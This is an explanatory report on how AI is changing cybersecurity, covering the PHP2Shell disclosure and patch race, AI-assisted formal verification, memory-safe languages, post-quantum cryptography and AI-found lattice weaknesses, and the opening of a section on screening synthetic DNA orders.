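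On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on a PHP server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more in September.

In this case, people had found the weakness, and AI helped to prove that it was dangerous. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that Calif used AI to build working exploits for bugs that developers had left unfixed because they seemed impossible to exploit. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that recent models have improved more clearly at exploiting flaws than at discovering them. Developers of other old projects may therefore need to recheck bugs they once judged harmless.

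Three groups reported the same underlying problem within two weeks, which suggests that searchers with similar tools find the same flaws, as Rescorla expects. An attacker might therefore have found it too. The foundation made the fix its top priority on 11 August, and developers eventually worked on it day and night and through weekends, but they still needed 71 days to release it.

### The leak and the release

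The plan was to give fixes to the largest web hosts under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set date. Much of the web would then be protected from these flaws before anyone outside the group could study the fixes.

On 17 October, four days before the flaws became public, somebody tried to exploit PHP2Shell on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract and record attacks. Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026) notes that Amazon could not say how the information got out, or whether attackers had hit real systems by then. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

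At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the foundation had planned to publish the fixes, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. The team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, which gave administrators less than a day to prepare. It announced the update as critical but did not say which versions of PHP the flaws affected. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the team reserved the right to publish even sooner if details leaked or attacks began.

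Amazon recorded more attempts between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on 21 October. They came from different addresses, which suggests that more than one group had the details. The fixes came out at 13:40 UTC, 20 minutes early, according to a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

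Attackers reacted within minutes. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had seen thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following day (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

Some banks and airlines in Japan took services offline as a precaution, and Censys' *PHP2Shell* describes government agencies across Europe doing the same with their websites.

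### How much damage attackers did

On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attack succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency, said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than the agency had expected when it planned for the release. But a researcher at the start-up Tolmo said its team had built a working exploit in less than a day. Both accounts can be true, because an exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings.

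Two days later, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity published evidence that attackers had successfully attacked decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes. These prove that real attackers had a working exploit, but they don't show how often it would work elsewhere, because Karimi had set up the decoys to be easy to attack.

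By the morning of 26 October, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts on its decoys and sensors, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Of those addresses, 171 were not just probing but sending code for the target to run. SC Media UK still knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

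But on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls (devices that filter traffic between networks) and breaching a network linked to the US government. Palo Alto's retraction is a reason to treat early attributions with care. If this one is right, PHP2Shell seriously harmed a few selected targets, even though the mass break-ins that many people feared did not happen.

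Whittaker, who had also expected mass break-ins, attributes the low number of known victims to the embargo, which largely held, and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the number of known victims, because the rush to patch and the temporary closures may have helped keep it low, and intruders may have got into other systems without anyone noticing yet.

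The difficulty of the exploit may not protect anyone for long. The security company Trail of Bits has built an unreleased exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, says works against standard server configurations. An attacker with a similar exploit could do much more harm to servers that are still unpatched.

### How quickly administrators installed the fix

*Reputation Radar #17* reports that the security company Qualys counted about 156 million installations of PHP and found that 199,000 of them, or 0.13%, had the patch within 12 hours. That is little time to install a patch, but Cloudflare had already seen hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks by then. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that much of the internet was still vulnerable and that patching would probably go on for some time.

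This is hard to measure precisely. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* scans the internet and sorts servers by the version of PHP they report. If a server reports an affected version in one scan and a fixed version in the next, somebody must have updated it. This method misses servers inside private networks. It can also count a safe server as vulnerable, because some suppliers add a fix to an older version without changing its number. It counts installations rather than websites, and one server can host hundreds of sites.

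Some server owners had no official patch to install. The PHP project fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 but not 8.1 or older, although the flaws affect versions going back more than a decade. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions. Their owners have to upgrade, which may break their programs, or find someone else to repair the old version.

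Administrators who installed the October patch soon had to install another. On 19 November, PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which completed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Another PHP flaw had become public on 23 October, two days after the first patches. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that its fix was expected in the November updates. So for almost four weeks, even administrators who installed every patch immediately had no official patch for a flaw that attackers could read about.

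### Why a fix starts a race

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to see what the developers changed, and therefore roughly where the flaw was. This is unavoidable for open-source software, whose code is public, and attackers can make similar comparisons of closed software. Publishing a fix therefore starts a race between the people installing it and the people using it to work out an attack.

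Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce skill, but Murphy and Stone found that AI makes it quicker. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI framework, built by attackers, that analyses patches and generates exploits, though its existence doesn't show how many of those exploits succeed. Wiz warned that AI had also removed an old obstacle to exploiting PHP2Shell, the need to adapt an exploit to each build of PHP.

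A simple calculation shows how much speed matters. If administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every *h* days, and a working exploit appears *t* days after the patch is released, the share of machines still exposed when the exploit appears is 2^(−t/h). This model is illustrative and does not describe PHP.

| Time to patch half of the remaining machines | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if it takes 5 days | Exposed if it takes 1 day |
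|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost none | 3% | 50% |
| 7 days | 5% | 61% | 91% |
| 30 days | 50% | 89% | 98% |

If administrators patch half of the remaining machines every seven days, they fix 95% in time when the exploit takes a month. When it takes five days, they fix only 39% in time, even though they patch at the same speed. To get back to 95%, they would have to patch half of the remaining machines in little more than a day. The 39% is also below the 50% point at which defenders in the earlier worked model stop benefiting from better tools.

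The calculation leaves out machines that nobody will ever patch. If a fifth of the machines run a version with no fix, at least a fifth stay exposed no matter how quickly the rest are patched. If attackers have the exploit before the patch comes out, as some did on 17 October, every machine is exposed at the start.

### Measuring the time to exploitation

Google's security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018–19 and only five days in 2023. Some recent cases have been faster. Researchers disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, on 17 July 2026, and working exploit code appeared online within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026). The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came four days before the patch.

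These averages cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are a small minority. Among AI-discovered flaws, the share is about 1.3%, based on the VulnCheck count described earlier. An organisation that treated every flaw as an emergency would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody attacks. To help organisations set priorities, the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. It added both PHP2Shell flaws on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to act.

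Averages for recent years also tend to be too short at first, because the slower attacks haven't happened yet. A flaw published last month may first be attacked next year, and the average can't include that delay until then.

Exploitation also appears in the statistics only if somebody notices it. Amazon, Karimi and the Delft group all run decoys that record attacks. As people run more decoys, they will discover more exploited flaws and record earlier attacks on them. Once a flaw is public, companies can also search their old records for signs that it was exploited. Better detection may therefore explain some of the rise in known exploitation, though it doesn't explain how exploit code for WordPress appeared within hours.

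The share of flaws exploited can mislead in the other direction. If AI doubles the number of published flaws while the number exploited rises by half, the share falls by a quarter even though defenders face more attacks. The share also depends on what counts as exploitation. For PHP2Shell, that could be the millions of attempts, the 35 successes against Karimi's decoys or the few reported victims.

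### What slows installation

On the day of the release, many people who run servers first had to work out whether they used PHP. They then had to find the right package and check that the fix had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Software often contains other software, so an organisation may depend on PHP without having chosen it. The owner of a firewall like the compromised ones may not know what software it runs, and usually has to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

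Testing takes time as well. PHP's developers had delayed a fix partly because they feared breaking other people's programs, so a hospital or bank had good reason to try the patch on a spare system before installing it everywhere. Installation can also mean restarting a service that customers use all day. Factories and power companies may run equipment that they can stop only a few times a year or that is too old to receive updates.

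The same staff also have other patches to install. The developers of Node.js, another widely used system for running web software, had announced a security release for 21 October. Less than a week later, attackers exploited a separate flaw in software that many web programs use to decompress data. Efforts to find flaws with AI, like Project Glasswing, are likely to produce more weeks like this. The PHP security team published 15 flaws between July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Whittaker notes that reports to the project are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same.

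Many organisations install updates far too slowly to stay ahead of exploits. In the UK government survey described earlier, fewer than a third of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks. If an exploit arrives in five days, even a business that follows such a policy may install the update too late. Trailing-edge organisations will find it hardest to speed up.

### The cost of hurrying

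Installing every patch immediately is also risky, because a bad update can stop a working system. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press described these failures in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

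The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Only the security agency's outage has been officially linked to patching, by the US director of national intelligence, who attributed it to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. One confirmed case is little evidence of how often rushed patching causes outages, but the agency has considerable technical skill, and a small organisation with no spare system to test on would probably run a greater risk.

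How quickly to install a fix depends on the flaw. A flaw that outsiders can reach from the internet, and that attackers are already trying to use, may justify a short outage. A less serious flaw on an isolated machine can wait for proper tests. Suppliers can reduce the risk of a faulty update by sending it to a small share of machines first and stopping if those machines fail. This takes some time, but far less than leaving each customer to test the update alone.

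### Protection without a patch

Several measures can shorten the patch gap or limit the damage while it lasts.

| Measure | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | Machines install a patch without waiting for someone to approve it | A faulty update can spread just as quickly, and unsupported software gets none |
| Temporary blocking rules | A filter in front of the server rejects requests that look like the attack | Attackers can change the request, and a broad rule can block real users |
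| Network separation | An intruder on the web server cannot easily reach payroll or medical records | The web server itself stays vulnerable |
| Multi-factor login | A stolen password is not enough to enter other systems | It does not stop an attack that needs no login |

Multi-factor login would not have stopped anyone from exploiting PHP2Shell, because the attack did not require an account, but it does make it harder for an intruder to get further with passwords stolen from the server. Network separation also limits how far an intruder can get, and both measures help against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Blocking rules are more specific, because someone has to know what an attack looks like before writing one.

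For PHP2Shell, these measures could only help temporarily. Barnes (2026) reported in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the PHP team knew of no complete substitute for updating. Qualys suggested turning off an optional feature of PHP on servers until they could be patched, but warned that this did not remove the flaw. Taking a site offline works better, but few organisations can stay offline for more than a day or two.

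Blocking the attackers' addresses would have achieved little. Amazon published six addresses behind the early attempts, and *Reputation Radar #17* found that most belonged to services anyone can rent, such as private networks that hide a user's location. Ordinary customers use the same services, and an attacker can move to another address in minutes. Amazon therefore advised administrators to investigate traffic from these addresses instead of blocking it. It also advised them to search their records from 17 October onwards, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

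## Replacing weak software and encryption before they are attacked

Administrators of PHP servers had to install emergency fixes for nine critical flaws in October and November 2026. They can expect more, because a patch removes only the flaws that somebody has found. Developers can also prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, write it in a language that prevents that kind of flaw, or replace an encryption method before anyone can break it. In the earlier worked model, faster patching raises f, the share of finds that the defender fixes in time, while these methods lower N, the number of flaws to find. Lowering N helps even an organisation that patches slowly.

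### Proving that a flaw is absent

Suppose that a program stores ten customer records, numbered 0 to 9, and a user types in a number i to choose one. If i is 5,000, the program may read a part of memory that holds something else, such as a password. The programmer therefore adds a step before the lookup:

- If i is less than 0, use 0.
- If i is more than 9, use 9.
- Otherwise, use i.

The programmer wants to be sure that the number used is always between 0 and 9. A tester could try a million values of i and still miss one that fails. A proof covers every value by taking the cases in turn. If i is less than 0, the program uses 0, and if i is more than 9, it uses 9. Both 0 and 9 are in range. In the only remaining case, i is already in range.

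Formal verification means proving such properties of a program in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The proof guarantees only the stated property, so a program that used 0 every time would also pass, even though nine of the ten customers would see somebody else's record.

Proofs about real programs are long. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of verified code per person per year. CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into instructions for a processor. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*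 (2025).

CompCert also provides some of the best evidence that verification is worth the effort. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to look for errors in C compilers and found more than 300 across the compilers they tested. After about six years of computing time, they had found errors in CompCert only in the parts its developers had not verified.

### What AI changes about the cost

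If a language model invents a step in a formal proof, a small program called a proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, whereas a reader may not notice an invented fact in an essay. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models and expects it to make verification much cheaper. At first the models needed a lot of help. An engineer at the verification company Galois found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could finish many hard steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project.

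On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover other programs that use the library, multithreaded code, larger inputs or other kinds of error.

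| What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Crashes from memory errors | Other flaws, such as a wrong answer or a missing password check |
| Inputs up to a set size | Larger inputs |
| Programs that do one thing at a time (single-threaded) | Errors that arise when several tasks share the same memory |
| Test programs built from the library | Programs that use the library in other ways |
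| The program as the verification tools model it | Faults in the proof checker, the compiler or the chip |

Anthropic compares the project with the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification says, which is a far stronger property than freedom from one kind of crash. The comparison shows that useful proofs now take little enough effort to write for many libraries at once, but it doesn't show that Claude could have repeated the seL4 proof 123 times.

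As proofs become easier to produce, human work also shifts to checking the properties being proved. A proof checker detects errors in a proof, but not whether somebody chose the wrong property to prove. If a model writes the program, the property and the proof, a person still has to read the property and decide whether it is what users need. This takes much less reading than reviewing all the code, but the reader must understand how an attacker might use the program.

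Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that with AI, security may come to depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells verification, and the forecast is most plausible for small programs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used code of fewer than 200,000 lines, and only where there is a definite plan for adopting the verified version. It recommends considering other measures as well for larger programs and for organisations that need results soon.

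### Languages that prevent memory errors

Developers can rule out many memory errors without writing proofs. In C, a program that has reserved space for ten numbers can read an eleventh and get whatever is stored there. It can also keep using memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may have stored something else there. Attackers exploit both errors to read secrets or take control of a machine. PHP's core is written in C, and part of PHP2Shell came from PHP corrupting its data when memory ran out.

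A memory-safe language prevents such errors automatically. Java and Python check each access while the program runs and reclaim memory only when nothing is using it. Rust's compiler does much of this work before the program runs. It tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. Doing this work early makes Rust suitable for operating systems and other software that has to be fast.

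Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, is the best-documented large test of switching to memory-safe languages. Google began to favour them for new code around 2019, and by 2022 most new code was memory-safe. It left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall just because other kinds of flaw became more common.

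This worked even though the old code stayed. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert, explains that most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The total number of flaws therefore falls if developers stop adding new ones.

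That estimate predates models like Mythos Preview, which found a flaw in OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. Old code may contain more flaws than its record suggests, and attackers with similar models can now look for them. This strengthens the case for replacing old code as well, at least where outsiders can send it data.

In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep estimated that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Rust figure rests on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, and people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But the difference is too large for age alone to explain, and Google caught the one Rust flaw before release. Google also had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often, so the safer language did not make development less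 reliable.

Memory safety doesn't prevent other kinds of flaws. A Rust program can still let the wrong person log in, and the organisers of DARPA's contest planted 23 flaws in programs written in Java, which is also memory-safe. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its checks in sections marked "unsafe", which is sometimes necessary for low-level work. Google's one Rust flaw was in such a section.

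### Translating old C code with AI

Rewriting millions of lines of C by hand would take too long, so in 2024 DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust. Conventional tools could already do this, but they translate line by line and mark most of the resulting code as unsafe, so it keeps the original's memory errors. A language model can try to infer the code's purpose and write it as a Rust programmer would. For example, it might replace a bare memory address with a list that stores its own length.

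The translation then has to behave like the original. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, use a fuzzer to generate more inputs, or try to prove that the two versions always produce the same results. They don't always want an exact match, since the original may contain the flaw they hope to remove. But other programs may depend on odd behaviour that nobody documented.

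Many AI-written patches that passed Team Atlanta's automatic checks were still wrong, even though a patch usually changes only a few lines. This is a reason for caution about using AI to translate whole libraries, which changes far more code. Somebody also has to maintain the translated code. If a volunteer has spent 20 years learning a C library, even a correct translation into a language they don't know may leave the project with nobody who understands its code.

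### Why today's encryption needs replacing

A program verified to carry out an encryption method correctly is still insecure if the method is weak. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) explains that for many methods, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but they don't know how hard that problem is.

The methods most at risk belong to public-key cryptography. It lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a computer sign data so that others can check where it came from. Banking websites, private messages and software updates depend on it. One common method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but no publicly known method can recover them from a 600-digit product in a reasonable time. Elliptic-curve cryptography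 relies on a different mathematical problem and allows much shorter keys.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could solve both problems. Nobody is known to have built one large and reliable enough to do so, but waiting for one would be a mistake. NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for code-breaking and protecting the government's secrets, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

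Suppose a hospital needs eight years to replace its encryption and must keep patients' records secret for 20 years. A record it sends under the old method in the eighth year must stay secret until year 28. If a suitable quantum computer appears before then, anyone who copied the encrypted record could use it to read the record. The hospital can't prevent this with a later software update, because the update wouldn't change a copy that someone else holds.

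Attackers can't forge a digital signature until they have a working attack, but signatures can take longer to replace than encryption. Many devices have a signature check built into the hardware, and NSA notes that changing it may mean buying new equipment.

The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST has standardised several, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A related puzzle is to find secret numbers from a set of equations. Two numbers are easy to find from two exact equations, such as 2x + 3y = 19 and 5x + y = 15. If somebody adds a small unknown error to each total, the solver has to consider many possibilities, and with hundreds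 of secret numbers the known methods take far too long.

### Testing the replacements with AI

Cryptographers trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, and AI can now help with those attempts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for standardisation. Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), it cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day of the public announcement, and no production system used it, so nobody had to replace it.

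The results Anthropic published on 30 November concern methods already in use. An internal Claude model had found them, along with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The equations in a module lattice follow a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller but gives attackers something to exploit.

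The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had believed. If an attack took 2^n steps, where n is the size of each patterned block, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it took n^(log₂ n) steps, a simple quasi-polynomial formula, the number would rise only from 2^64 to 2^81.

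These figures illustrate only growth and leave out enormous extra factors in the computation the attack would need. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, roughly estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks on the two standards need much less computation, and even they are far out of reach. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, so the slower growth with n does not directly make them weaker.

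CIRG nonetheless expects the attack to improve soon, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. It recommends continuing to switch, because a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also advises organisations to choose the strongest version each application can support, and to consider hybrids, in which two computers agree on a key using two methods at once, so an attacker has to break both. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

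Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the repeating pattern. The panel considers the lack of a better quantum attack meaningful evidence that unpatterned lattices are secure. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence when the searchers tried harder, so the panel asks AI laboratories to report what they tried, what they could not break and how much effort they spent.

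On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up the switch to them, starting with their most critical systems.

### The unpublished findings

A separate set of discoveries caused most of the alarm that week. On 2 December, NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the faster switch (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

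Three days later, a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) gave a few more details. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had independently found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can correct them.

| | Published lattice results | Unpublished findings |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | 30 November 2026 | 2 December 2026, in outline only |
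| Found with | An Anthropic model | Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately |
| Concern | Some problems behind the new post-quantum methods | Some older methods now in use |
| Practical effect so far | None: the attack is far too expensive | No immediate threat, according to the US government and the two companies |
| Can outsiders check them? | Yes | No |

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from NSA's list of methods for operators to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less confident in this inference because NSA's earlier guidance had already excluded those curves. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Bruce Schneier heard the same about the curves from a source he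 considers reliable, with the warning that cryptographers call a method "broken" long before anyone can use the attack. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Soghoian also points out that NIST's statement appears to cover only the published lattice work. It therefore offers reassurance about the new methods but little information about how long the old ones will last. The unpublished findings also change the reason for hurrying. Outsiders can partly follow the progress of quantum computers because the machines are large and expensive, but a mathematical discovery can come without warning and may work on computers that attackers already own.

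### Deadlines and progress

In October 2026, before the announcements, NIST published its final timetable, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the timetable deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Organisations may still use a deprecated method but accept some risk by doing so. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will not allow these methods at all after 2035.

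| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| US federal agencies | Agreeing on keys by 2030, signatures by 2031 |
| Users of NIST standards | Old methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| UK organisations (2025 guidance) | Plans by 2028, most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| EU member states (2025 roadmap) | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk systems by the end of 2030 |
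| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems in the first half of 2027 |

The deadline for new purchases comes from EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that NIST plans to bring its own dates forward, and that Google plans to have its Chrome browser stop trusting certificate authorities that use the 256-bit curve P-256. Certificate authorities vouch for websites' identities, so a browser maker can force thousands of websites to change by refusing to trust the old method.

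Progress has been quickest where a few companies control both ends of a connection. By October 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, mostly because browsers had updated automatically. Adoption of post-quantum signatures was much further behind, and the Cloudflare figure doesn't cover a hospital's internal network or a factory's control equipment.

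Those organisations first have to find out where they use the old methods, the kind of inventory Equifax failed to keep. They also need systems that let them change methods again without an outage, since the replacements might turn out to be weak. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and would be likely to take important systems down. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, calls the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. But each month of delay lets eavesdroppers collect more data that must stay secret for decades.

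### Whether to slow the research

The discoveries also started a dispute over who may look for more. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) says the *New York Times* reported that NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google had also paused, and that NSA was considering rules under which researchers would need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first.

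VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory had paused, and NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In their joint statement, the companies do not mention a pause. They say they have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

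The case for restriction is that a discovery can leak. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A software company can usually patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing a weak encryption method everywhere takes years, so a leaked encryption weakness would do damage for much longer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how sensitive work like this proceeds.

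The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. The joint statement cites this argument with approval. Soghoian agrees, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

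The companies have an interest in continuing their research, but the discoveries support Goldwasser. Two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other, much as three groups reported the same PHP problem within two weeks. Others with similar models could probably do the same. The NSA has an interest too, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and may benefit if a weakness stays secret. Soghoian would prefer NIST to speak for the government and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

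A compromise could pause research on attacking old encryption methods but let laboratories keep testing the new ones. Defenders already have enough reason to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so a more powerful attack on them would add little and could do great harm if it leaked. Research on the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, is more valuable because governments are about to make the world depend on them, and a weakness will be easiest to fix before that happens. A pause on all cryptography research would stop laboratories from testing these replacements just as organizations rush to install them.

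## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA and the people who place them. Someone with a digital design for a dangerous virus still has to make the virus, which usually takes DNA bought from a specialist company. The customer sends the company a sequence of the four DNA letters, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. Screening gives the company a chance to stop a dangerous design before it becomes a physical object.

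### Why DNA is the checkpoint

AI is making the design work easier. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the American think tank IFP, gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model that researchers used to design working viruses that infect bacteria. The essay's writers work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Language models from mid-2025 did not substantially help the novices with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but those who had the models did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. The writers expect newer models to help more.

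Sentinel and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where someone might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They preferred DNA partly because almost every way of engineering a pandemic virus requires it. A supplier can also learn what a customer wants to make from a DNA order, but can learn almost nothing about this from an order for pipettes. Long, accurate DNA is also hard to produce, so only about 200 companies sell pieces as long as a gene. A third of these companies are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

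### How screening works

The supplier checks the customer's employer and published research, and whether the customer is on a sanctions list. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a close match, a person examines the order and may ask the customer what the DNA is for and whether a biosafety committee has approved the work. The supplier then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

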